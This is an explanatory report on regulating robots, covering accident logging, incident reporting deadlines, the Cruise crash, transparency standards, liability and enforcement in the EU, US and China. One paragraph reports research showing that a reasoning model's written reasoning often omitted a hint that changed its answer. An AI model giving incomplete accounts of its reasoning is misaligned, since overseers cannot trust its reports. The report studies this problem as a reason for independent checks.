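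Storing video costs much more than storing numbers. A log that records 200 bytes ten times a second produces 63 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. Video at 4 megabits per second takes up 43 gigabytes a day, or almost 16 terabytes a year. A maker will therefore probably record the numbers continuously and save video only around events such as a hard stop. But if a robot doesn't detect that it has hit someone, it won't save the video. The patrol robot could keep the last seven days of video, about 300 gigabytes, and let any employee preserve it by pressing a button.

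### A flight recorder for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state, including its decisions. They argue that flying is safe partly because independent investigators examine accidents in public and the industry acts on the findings. Winfield also wrote in Robohub that operating an autonomous system without such a recorder should be illegal.

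The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft are expensive, few in number and similar to one another, whereas robots range from vacuum cleaners to humanoids. A recorder for a robotic lawnmower should be much simpler than one for a machine that can close a town's valves. But the cost of a memory card is a weak reason to leave a recorder out of any robot strong enough to injure someone.

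A bigger obstacle is that few countries have specialists to read the recordings. An aircraft accident goes to a permanent body of specialists, but an accident in the heating plant would usually go to a workplace inspector who may never have seen a robot's log. A common file format would help, because an inspector could then use the same software for every make of robot.

### What a log reveals about a learned model

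An investigator can use a conventional robot's log to find the rule that failed. If a learned model controls the robot, the log records only the input image and the output command. The model computes that command using millions or billions of numerical weights, and no single weight explains the result.

Investigators can still replay the event by feeding the saved image into the same version of the model. They confirm that it makes the same mistake, then change one thing in the image at a time. If the model reads "21" correctly once they remove a reflection from the tag, the reflection probably caused the error. This identifies what in the scene mattered, but not why the model is sensitive to it or what else might cause errors.

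Replay works only if someone has kept the exact model, the full input and any random numbers the model used. If the model ran on a supplier's server and the supplier has since retired that version, nobody can replay the event. A maker should therefore archive every version it releases for at least as long as it keeps the logs.

Some newer robots use models that write out their reasoning, but this text can omit factors that influenced a decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but investigators still have to check the written reasoning against the sensor data.

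### Logging rules and retention periods

Two EU laws require robots to keep logs.

| Law | What the log covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk AI | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Six months |
| Machinery Regulation, safety software | Interventions and the versions uploaded after the sale | Five years from the upload |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Data on decisions by software that performs a safety function | One year from collection |

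Because the retention periods differ, some records may be gone by the time an inspector needs them. Suppose an inspector learns in November that the valve robot nearly hit a fitter in March. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed, so the maker and the heating company may have deleted theirs. The list of software versions still exists. The data on the braking decision exist only if the robot counts as self-evolving, and it is unclear whether it does if the maker froze its model before sale.

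The AI Act describes the purposes of the log but specifies its data fields only for remote biometric identification. A maker of valve robots could argue that "valve 21 closed, 3:12" is enough, although that entry would not help anyone find out why the valve closed. A harmonised standard could list the required fields, as aviation rules do for flight recorders.

The maker and the user must each keep the logs under their control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, has this condition for makers, and the European Union (2024) text has a similar one for users. If the robot stores all its logs on the maker's server, the heating company has nothing to keep. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. It covers raw data better than the results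 the software derives from it, so the company should ask for both in the purchase contract.

The anti-tampering rules in the EU's Machinery Regulation also require a machine to be able to show at all times, in an easily accessible form, which safety software it is running. A fitter could photograph the version number right after an accident, before an overnight update replaces it. But the Regulation lets only an authority request the tracing log and decision data, so it gives the heating company, the injured fitter and researchers no right to see them.

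### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A log helps a regulator only if the regulator knows that something has happened. Several laws could require a report about the same robot.

| Law | Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Maker | 15 days |
| AI Act | Death | Maker | 10 days |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Maker | 2 days |
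| CER Directive | Significant disruption of an essential service | Designated operator | 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Maker | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
| US crash reporting order | Serious crash of an automated vehicle | Maker or operator | 5 days |

The AI Act sets outer deadlines for reporting, but the maker must report as soon as it establishes a link between the AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. Until it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The reporting duty starts with the other rules for high-risk AI, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses.

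The two-day deadline is narrow because it applies only if a serious disruption is also "irreversible." Suppose the robot closes the wrong valve and leaves 40,000 homes without heat for six hours in January. The operator has to report within 24 hours under the CER Directive, but the robot's maker can argue that the disruption was reversible because the heat came back. If pipes freeze and burst in 300 of the homes, the maker probably has 15 days to report, because that is serious harm to property. If someone dies of cold, the maker has 10 days, since the Act also covers harm that AI causes indirectly. The two-day deadline would clearly apply only if the mistake destroyed something like a boiler. "Serious" alone would have been a better test, because the maker may be running the same software in 200 other plants on the same cold night.

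Under European Union rules, a user who notices a serious incident must immediately tell the maker, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the maker doesn't answer, the user takes over its reporting duty. The July amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but not for those used in critical infrastructure. The valve robot's maker would therefore report to a national authority even if it had trained the model itself.

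Makers of connected products already have to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, under a duty that took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If an intruder uses a flaw in the patrol robot's radio link, the robot's maker must send a first warning within a day.

These rules generally don't cover near misses, such as a wrong valve request that the supervisor refuses in time. In aviation, NASA has collected such cases since the 1970s through a confidential scheme that lets pilots report their own mistakes. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so a similar scheme could reveal a faulty model months before it hurts anyone.

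### The American crash reporting order

Since June 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes. The order applies if the automation was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting just because the software disengaged at the last moment.

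NHTSA relaxed the order, effective 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly and can leave out those with less than about $1,000 of damage. For cars that only assist a driver, companies no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle was towed.

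The change reduces safety only slightly if a phone call still alerts the agency to the worst cases, and a report written after five days may be more accurate than one written overnight. The order also has an advantage over the AI Act because it covers crashes regardless of their cause, while the Act requires a report only once the maker accepts that its AI probably contributed. Researchers can compare crash rates only if companies also report the crashes they blame on someone else.

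### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 best shows the weakness of self-reporting. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

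Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and the taxi's records were good enough for them to reconstruct what the software had done. It had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although a side camera showed her legs. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

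According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. Staff also met city and federal officials that day. They planned to play the video without describing it, but a poor internet connection disrupted it in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

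On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded to a collision, and later faced financial penalties.

| Date | Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission | Failure to give complete information | $112,500 |
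| September 2024 | NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and closer supervision |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | False report meant to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive them. In its agreement with prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation, and a bad connection would not easily explain an omission from a written report.

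The three penalties total about $2.1 million, all for Cruise's account of the crash rather than the crash itself. Losing its permits and officials' trust cost the company far more than the fines. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

The relevant staff knew the facts within hours, so more time would not have made the reports complete. The problem was that officials depended on Cruise to choose and play the recording. A regulator could instead require the full, unedited recording from 30 seconds before the first contact until rescuers have freed everyone. A company could still delay or refuse, but showing only the first part of an accident would no longer count as compliance.

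### Instructions for the supervisor

A supervisor needs to know the robot's weaknesses before anything goes wrong. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the maker of high-risk AI to supply instructions that let users interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, circumstances that could create a risk, oversight measures, necessary maintenance and updates, and how to collect and read the logs.

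A supervisor of the valve robot can act on an instruction such as "In steam, the detector misses one leak in five. Check the pressure gauge before refusing a request." The statement "the leak detector is 99% accurate" would not be much use. It might still satisfy a careless assessor, because Article 13 requires "concise, complete, correct and clear" information but includes no test of whether a supervisor can use it. The heating company could test this by giving the instructions to a new employee and asking what to do when the camera fogs.

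IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard completed in 2021, describes transparency in measurable steps. It sets levels from 0, no transparency, to 5 for each of several groups, much like the five in Winfield's article. Winfield helped to lead the work, and the aim he gave in Robohub was to let designers assess a system objectively. For users, the levels might look like this on the patrol robot:

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
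|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about expected behaviour | A manual that describes what the robot does when it meets a person |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulator with staged leaks |
| 3 | An explanation of the latest action, on request | "I stopped because the scanner detected an object 1.4 metres ahead" |
| 4 | An answer to a "what if" question | "If the radio link failed here, I would stop" |
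| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user | A running commentary that gets shorter for experienced staff |

A higher level is not always better, because a commentary through the night would distract a supervisor who also has a boiler to watch. The standard lets a buyer choose a level for each group, so the heating company could choose level 3 for supervisors and a higher level for investigators, where the higher levels involve records of decisions and the reasons for them.

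Levels 3 and 4 are also difficult for a learned model. A program can correctly report that the override layer stopped the robot, because that layer follows written rules. If the model turned the robot left, a fluent explanation of why may be wrong. An explanation should therefore distinguish what the robot recorded from what a model inferred afterwards.

### Does showing the decisions help?

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether people understand a robot better when they can see its plan. Their small wheeled robot explored a room, avoided obstacles and looked for people, following a plan the researchers had written. Some participants saw only the robot, while others also saw a live diagram of the plan with the active parts highlighted. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about what the robot was doing and why.

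The people who saw the diagram understood the robot substantially better, both in an online experiment with a video and in one where visitors watched the real robot. They did not rate the robot as more intelligent, but in one of the experiments they were more likely to believe it was "thinking". The researchers had not expected this result, which is a reason for caution because people who believe a robot thinks may also assume it has common sense.

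The experiment supports showing a supervisor which goal the robot is pursuing, since even a simple display helped people with no training. However, it measured understanding over a few minutes, not whether anyone stopped a robot in time. The diagram also relied on the robot having a plan with named parts. A vision-language-action model has no such plan, so its maker would have to show something else, such as the object the robot has identified and the path it will take.

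### What a bystander can find out

Article 50 of the AI Act requires makers to design AI that interacts directly with people so that it tells them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It must tell them no later than the first interaction. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the new transparency rules began on 2 August.

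The rule does little for people who meet a robot in a pump room, because they can already see that it is a machine. It does not require anyone to tell them whether the robot has detected them, whether it is recording or who is responsible for it. A separate Article 50 rule on emotion recognition generally requires a shop to tell customers if it uses a robot to read their moods.

The disclosure rule in Article 50 may stop applying to some robots. Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to AI that is high-risk as part of a machine, and Article 50 is not among them. Nor is it on the list of requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. From August 2028, a robot that uses one model both to brake for people and to talk to them may therefore have no duty under the Act to identify itself, while a talking robot with a separate braking system still would.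 Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and the Commission could fix it by adding a similar duty to the delegated acts.

Most US drones must broadcast an identification signal from take-off until they shut down. The signal includes an identification number, the drone's speed and the location of its control station. Anyone nearby can receive it with a suitable phone app, but only the authorities can link the number to the owner's name. A neighbour can therefore report a drone without learning who owns it. Similar EU rules have applied to many drones since January 2024.

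Ground robots could copy this at low cost. The patrol robot could broadcast its number, its operating mode and a contact for its operator, and display the same number on its side for people without a phone. A witness to an accident could then tell which of twenty identical robots was involved.

### When a distant person is watching

A home robot poses the opposite problem from the one in Article 50, because people may think they are alone with a machine when a person is watching. The company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025. When NEO can't do a chore by itself, an employee can see through its cameras and control it. The company says owners must approve these sessions and can blur people in the video or put rooms off limits.

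These controls are sensible, but they belong to the owner, and a visiting friend, a cleaner or a child has not approved anything. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had ended up on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. Contract workers who labelled the images to train the software had shared them. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the testers had agreed to the recording and that the robots carried a bright sticker saying that they were recording. People can consent to a machine's camera without understanding that strangers will look at the pictures.

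A light on the robot that comes on whenever someone can see its video remotely would help everyone in the room. The light should draw power from the same circuit as the video link, so that neither a software fault nor an intruder can turn it off while video is streaming. When asked, the robot should also say whether a person is watching and which company employs them.

The Policing Project, which proposes rules for American police technology, would require officers to identify themselves and their agency at the start of two-way conversations through police robots. Automatic audit logs would record operators' commands, and the police would disclose how they used a robot in each deployment. They would also announce in advance where patrol robots will operate and why, unless they document significant reasons for secrecy. Advance notice lets residents object if all the robots are going to one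 neighbourhood, which they can't learn from a label on a single robot.

### China's planned rules for humanoids

China is preparing to make identification compulsory. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry invited comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, one of them on ethics. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describe what the ethics standard would require:

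- The robot continuously indicates that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It carries a unique code that nobody can alter.
- It obtains informed consent, protects private situations automatically, encrypts biometric data and deletes stored data within set periods.
- The user has to confirm intimate physical contact in advance and can switch off the robot's emotional mode with one press.
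- The robot does not encourage emotional dependence.
- When someone scraps the robot, its data are destroyed for good.

These are plans to write standards, and the comment period runs only from 3 to 9 December. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping with the draft. These companies know what is feasible, but they also have an interest in lenient rules.

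The proposal builds on earlier steps. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that an August draft covered identifiers and coding rules. In June, Beijing launched a platform that can give each humanoid an identity that lasts from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reported that the science ministry's ethical guidelines of 30 November call for easily recognisable markers and say that robots must not imitate human identity in ways that could mislead people.

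The unalterable identification code is the most useful part for investigators, provided they can also use it to look up the robot's software versions and repairs. The code alone would identify the robot that knocked someone over but not the software update it received the night before. Continuous self-identification is harder to judge until the standard specifies the signal. People in a care home would soon stop noticing a spoken reminder every few minutes, whereas a distinctive light would remain visible without interrupting anyone, though neither may be enough for a person with dementia.

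The deletion rules could also conflict with accident investigation. If a care robot erases its video after 24 hours and a family discovers a bruise on the third day, the video will already be gone. According to Stan, one of the other eight standards will cover data recording. That standard should require deletion to be suspended after an injury, a fall or a complaint.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that detailed records would reveal how their robots work. The concern is legitimate for source code, model weights and training data, which a competitor could copy. In 2022, Waymo persuaded a California court to block the release of parts of its permit application, including details of how its cars handle emergencies. Under NHTSA's order, companies can ask the agency to keep parts of a crash report confidential, including the written description of what happened. Tesla used this option in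 2025 to withhold descriptions of its robotaxis' crashes.

A crash description is much less valuable to a competitor than code, and much more valuable to the public. "The car turned left across a cyclist's path at 12 miles per hour" describes a failure without revealing how to build the car. Competitors might learn to avoid the same failure, which is one reason to collect such reports. Regulators should therefore require a specific explanation of the commercial harm before redacting a description.

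Different audiences can also receive different amounts of information. An investigator can examine the model in confidence, a customer can get the error rates and failure modes, and the public can get the number of accidents per million hours. This approach also applies to the figures that driverless taxi companies withheld from Senator Markey. The frequency of cars' requests for help indicates the quality of the service but reveals little of the engineering behind it.

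### Privacy

The privacy objection is stronger, because a good recorder on a patrol robot also records people. Its video shows when fitters arrive, how long they rest and whom they talk to. A manager could use the video to discipline them, and could use the command log to count how often each supervisor stops the robot. Supervisors who worry about that count will hesitate to press the stop button.

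The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, so it doesn't justify keeping all video for that long. The heating company can keep the numerical log, which contains few personal details, and delete the video after a week unless someone reports an event. It can encrypt the video so that opening it requires two keys, one held by the plant manager and one by the workers' representative. An agreement could also limit the use of the command log to safety investigations and training.

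Aviation solved a similar conflict over cockpit voice recorders, which pilots feared their employers would use against them. Investigators can use the recordings, but US law bars the NTSB from publishing them. The board can publish transcripts of only the parts relevant to an accident.

Drone pilots have also objected to remote identification on privacy grounds, because it reveals their location. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a US appeals court rejected a challenge to the rule, reasoning that people usually have no reasonable expectation of privacy while flying a drone in the open air. The pilot's safety is a stronger objection, because an angry neighbour can use a phone to find the pilot. Showing the pilot's position only to the police would reduce that risk and still let the neighbour report the drone.

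## How compliance is checked and enforced

The company that built a robot is usually the first to check whether it complies with the law. The heating company's patrol robot can lawfully enter the boiler hall before any official or outside engineer has examined it. Public authorities tend to step in later, after a complaint or an accident, and a court gets involved only if someone sues.

### Who assesses a robot before sale

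Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the robot's compliance. It must keep the file for at least ten years. Annex I of the regulation determines whether a notified body must also take part.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
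| Patrol robot that brakes by fixed rules | The maker |
| Separately sold device that detects people | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
| Separately sold safety component with self-evolving, machine-learning behaviour | A notified body |
| Robot with such software built in | A notified body for that software, the maker for the rest |

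A notified body can examine one specimen of a design and leave the maker to ensure that later units match it. Alternatively, it can approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or examine an individual unit, which would suit a one-off machine. The notified body's identification number then follows the CE mark. If there is no number, a buyer can generally assume that the maker assessed the robot without a notified body.

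Without a harmonised standard, the maker of a detection device has to go to a notified body. But Annex I does not mention humanoids, so the maker of a humanoid without self-evolving safety software may assess the robot without one, even though no published standard covers walking robots. This is hard to justify, because a maker without agreed tests needs an outside opinion more than a maker that has them.

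The Commission can fix this by adding humanoids to Annex I. A product belongs among those that always need outside assessment if it has a serious inherent risk and harmonised standards are lacking, and a strong humanoid arguably meets both conditions. Member states send the Commission accident data only every five years, and the first deadline was in July 2025, when few humanoids were in use. But any member state can raise a concern sooner, and the Commission must then assess the category immediately.

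Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess robots, have no harmonised standard for learned braking software, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same robot. The maker chooses and pays the body, which gives the maker a reason to look for a lenient one. The Commission can investigate a body's competence and require a government to withdraw the body's designation.

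The AI Act does not require outside assessment of AI used in critical infrastructure. From December 2027, the maker of the valve robot will therefore check its own valve software under an internal procedure, even though that software could cut off a town's heat. Braking software that keeps learning and could injure a fitter does need an independent assessment.

Surgical robots may fall under two sets of rules, because the AI Act still applies directly to medical devices but no longer to machinery. *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, suggests that AI for arm movement or collision avoidance may count as machinery, while AI that recognises tissue is more likely to be part of the medical device. The maker may have to put different parts of one robot through different assessments.

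### Checks after the sale

If the robot comes from outside the EU, the importer must make sure that the manufacturer has completed the right assessment. Once the robot is at work, labour inspectors check how the employer uses it, and market surveillance authorities deal with the product itself. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that a robot presents a risk evaluates it, and the maker has to cooperate.
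2. If the robot breaks the rules, the authority orders the maker to correct the problem within a reasonable period.
3. If the maker fails to do so, the authority restricts or bans sales, withdraws unsold robots or recalls those already in use.
4. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure stands, and the other countries must take matching action.

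If one country discovers that the patrol robot's brakes fail on wet floors, this can therefore lead to a recall in 200 plants across Europe. A government can also act against a robot that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, which is useful while standards lag behind the technology. But the process depends on someone noticing the danger. Makers must report risks they know about, and authorities otherwise learn of dangers largely through accidents, complaints and their own sampling.

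An authority may demand a robot's source code if it needs the code to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, which does not cover the millions of numerical weights in a learned model. The authority can still demand all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity. For a learned model, test results and the exact version of the model would be more useful than code.

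Each EU country sets its own penalties under the Machinery Regulation, so the same fault could cost a maker far more in one country than in another. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and may include criminal penalties for serious violations. For breaches of its duties on high-risk systems, the AI Act sets a common maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

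Competitors can also enforce some rules. CMS's *Physical AI*, a law firm's overview of robot regulation, notes that German unfair competition law allows challenges to misleading claims about a robot's autonomy, security or CE conformity. A rival robot maker has a commercial reason to bring such a challenge and may have the skill to spot a false claim that an inspector would miss.

### Compensation under the new liability rules

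*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless, and it counts software as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones.

A person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law reflects it, and not every country is ready. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

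The directive covers only harm suffered by individuals, and it excludes property they use exclusively for professional purposes. A fitter could claim for a scalded arm, and a resident could claim for burst pipes at home. The heating company could not claim for a ruined boiler and would have to rely on its contract with the maker.

The fitter's main difficulty would be getting evidence, since the Machinery Regulation gives her no right to see the robot's logs. Under the directive, once she has shown a court that her claim is plausible, the maker must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than as a year of unsorted video.

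The fitter must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when required.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, for instance if the robot accelerated towards the fitter instead of braking.

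If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This matters most for learned models, because a claimant can rarely explain why a network misread a scene. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Short retention periods weaken the disclosure duty. The fitter has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the maker may lawfully delete some logs after six months or a year. If the logs are gone when she sues, the maker cannot disclose them, and it is unclear whether a court would presume a defect for that reason alone. Anyone hurt by a robot therefore has good reason to ask the maker immediately, in writing, to keep its records.

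The directive also limits makers' traditional defence of showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use it if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within their control, and "control" includes being able to supply updates. If the patrol robot learns a dangerous shortcut in its sixth month, the maker will struggle to use this defence. The maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that argument.

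A supervisor's mistake does not protect the maker from liability. If a defective robot requests the wrong closure and the supervisor approves it, the maker is still liable to an injured resident for the full damage. This makes it harder to shift the cost of a bad design onto the supervisor, although the maker could still try to recover part of the money under national law.

The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay for the damage. Centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

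The new directive already provides most of what the charger comparison supports for physical injuries from robots. The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The remaining gap mainly concerns users' liability. The withdrawn proposal would have helped victims prove that someone's negligent use of AI caused their injury. Without it, a fitter who blames the heating company for an untrained supervisor must rely on national law.

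### Five American regulators

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark. Responsibility depends mainly on where and how people use the robot.

| Use | Federal agency | Check before sale | Main power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | None | Fines employers |
| Road | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | Orders recalls |
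| Air | Federal Aviation Administration | Depends on the drone and its use | Fines operators and suspends certificates |
| Home | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Generally none for robots | Seeks recalls |
| Medical treatment | Food and Drug Administration | The agency reviews surgical robots | Acts against unsafe devices |

The agency responsible for a humanoid robot depends on how the robot is used, even when the hardware is the same. OSHA is responsible for the safety of staff around it in a warehouse, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible if the maker sells it for housework. In a hospital, a humanoid that carries linen is mainly a workplace safety matter, while one that takes part in surgery needs review as a medical device.

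OSHA has no binding standard specifically for robots, but it can apply its general rules on machine guards and on locking off power during repairs. It can also use the general duty clause, a 1970 provision that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

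Voluntary standards help prove that a danger was known and that there was a way to reduce it. If R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, lists crushing by a robot arm as a hazard and describes a safeguard, an employer can hardly claim otherwise. OSHA's guidance on robots draws on ISO 10218, according to *Make Room for Robots* (Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). This approach works much less well for humanoids, because OSHA has no published standard to point to.

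OSHA's fines are also modest. The 2025 maximum is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The employer pays the fine, even if the maker designed the robot badly. Lawsuits under state law put more pressure on makers. The claimant normally has to prove a defect, but American courts give both sides broad access to each other's documents, and a jury can award far more than OSHA's maximum fine.

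### Robots on pavements

States and cities set most of the rules for delivery robots on pavements. Virginia passed the first state law on them in 2017, and many other states followed. A Pennsylvania law from 2020 allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. An empty robot at both limits has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 27 times as much as the first patrol robot at full speed. Some states also limit their cities' power to impose stricter rules.

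City policies vary widely. Moe and Andrews report that Toronto in Canada and the US cities of Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes. Los Angeles allows them but limits their speed and weight, and requires data sharing and signs that meet disability access rules. In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the city's trial by mid-April 2026, and over a quarter of them also submitted incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs. More than 1,000 reports justify an investigation, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of accidents per journey, because people with bad experiences are more likely to sign.

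Cities have less power over drones because the federal government controls the airspace. They can still regulate the ground below, as Princeton, Texas, did when it set operating hours for drone delivery hubs.

Inspectors lack a finished technical standard for pavement robots. Moe and Andrews point to drafts in the ISO 4448 series on how these robots should behave around people and how companies should report incidents. Once ISO has finished them, a city could make parts of the series a condition of its permits. Until then, it could set its own simple test, such as whether the robot stops and leaves enough room for a wheelchair to pass.

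### Mandatory standards in China

China's recommended national standards have codes beginning with GB/T, and its mandatory ones have codes beginning with GB. Under its Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory standard. Its Product Quality Law allows officials to stop production and sales, confiscate the products and impose a fine of up to three times their value. In serious cases they can revoke the company's licence.

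Harmonised standards are voluntary in Europe. China's mandatory standards give inspectors a clear test and make it easier for small makers to know exactly what to do. But a mandatory standard can also block a better design. If it required a particular warning light, for example, a maker could not replace the light with a signal that blind people would also notice.

China requires outside checks before sale through a compulsory certification scheme for products on an official list. This scheme is separate from mandatory standards, so a product covered by a mandatory standard does not necessarily need an outside check. The nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots that China announced in December 2026 are still plans, so inspectors cannot use them yet.

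### Proposals for a robotics regulator

Law professor Ryan Calo proposed a single federal body for robots in a 2014 Brookings paper, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. He argued that American agencies were dealing with robots piecemeal and lacked expertise. When Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration, the road safety agency had to ask NASA to examine the cars' software. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to replace it.

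Calo's commission would start with a handful of engineers and legal experts. It would fund research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, and give courts its opinion in complicated cases. It would not make or enforce rules, at least initially. He answers four objections:

- New agencies can be inefficient or fall under the influence of the industry they deal with. Calo accepts this but says it applies to all agencies, and that the United States created new ones for radio, railways and aviation.
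- Regulation could hold back a young industry. He agrees that general enforcement would be premature, which is why his commission would only advise.
- Existing bodies, such as the standards agency NIST, could provide the expertise. He concedes that this could work in theory but thinks that scattered expertise will make less sense as robots become more important.
- The writer Cory Doctorow could not think of a legal principle for robots that would not be equally useful for computers. Calo replies that robots act physically. Someone who loses a document when a program freezes usually cannot sue the software company, but the law treats broken bones differently.

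The third objection has become stronger since 2014 because the road and aviation agencies now have detailed programmes for automated vehicles and drones. Leesakul, Clos and Hyde (2024), in *Not the Law's First Rodeo*, similarly argue that existing British and EU law can already govern robots that work beside people. They see particular promise in the Machinery Regulation, which allows protective devices instead of the fences that would defeat the purpose of such robots. But they acknowledge that it is hard to trace an error to a developer, operator or producer.

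That difficulty supports a narrower version of Calo's idea: a small advisory team that can read logs and replay a model's decisions. The team could help all five federal agencies, as well as state inspectors who see one robot accident in ten years. It would not fill gaps in their legal powers, because it could not order a recall.

Moe and Andrews would instead help officials find the rules that already exist. They begin with the kind of space a robot uses. Product safety and liability law applies in private interiors. In semi-public places, such as malls and underground stations, the institution in charge sets conditions. Traffic law and permits apply on streets and pavements, and aviation rules apply in the air. They then ask whether the robot deals with one consenting person or with a crowd of strangers, and how much it depends on shared infrastructure.

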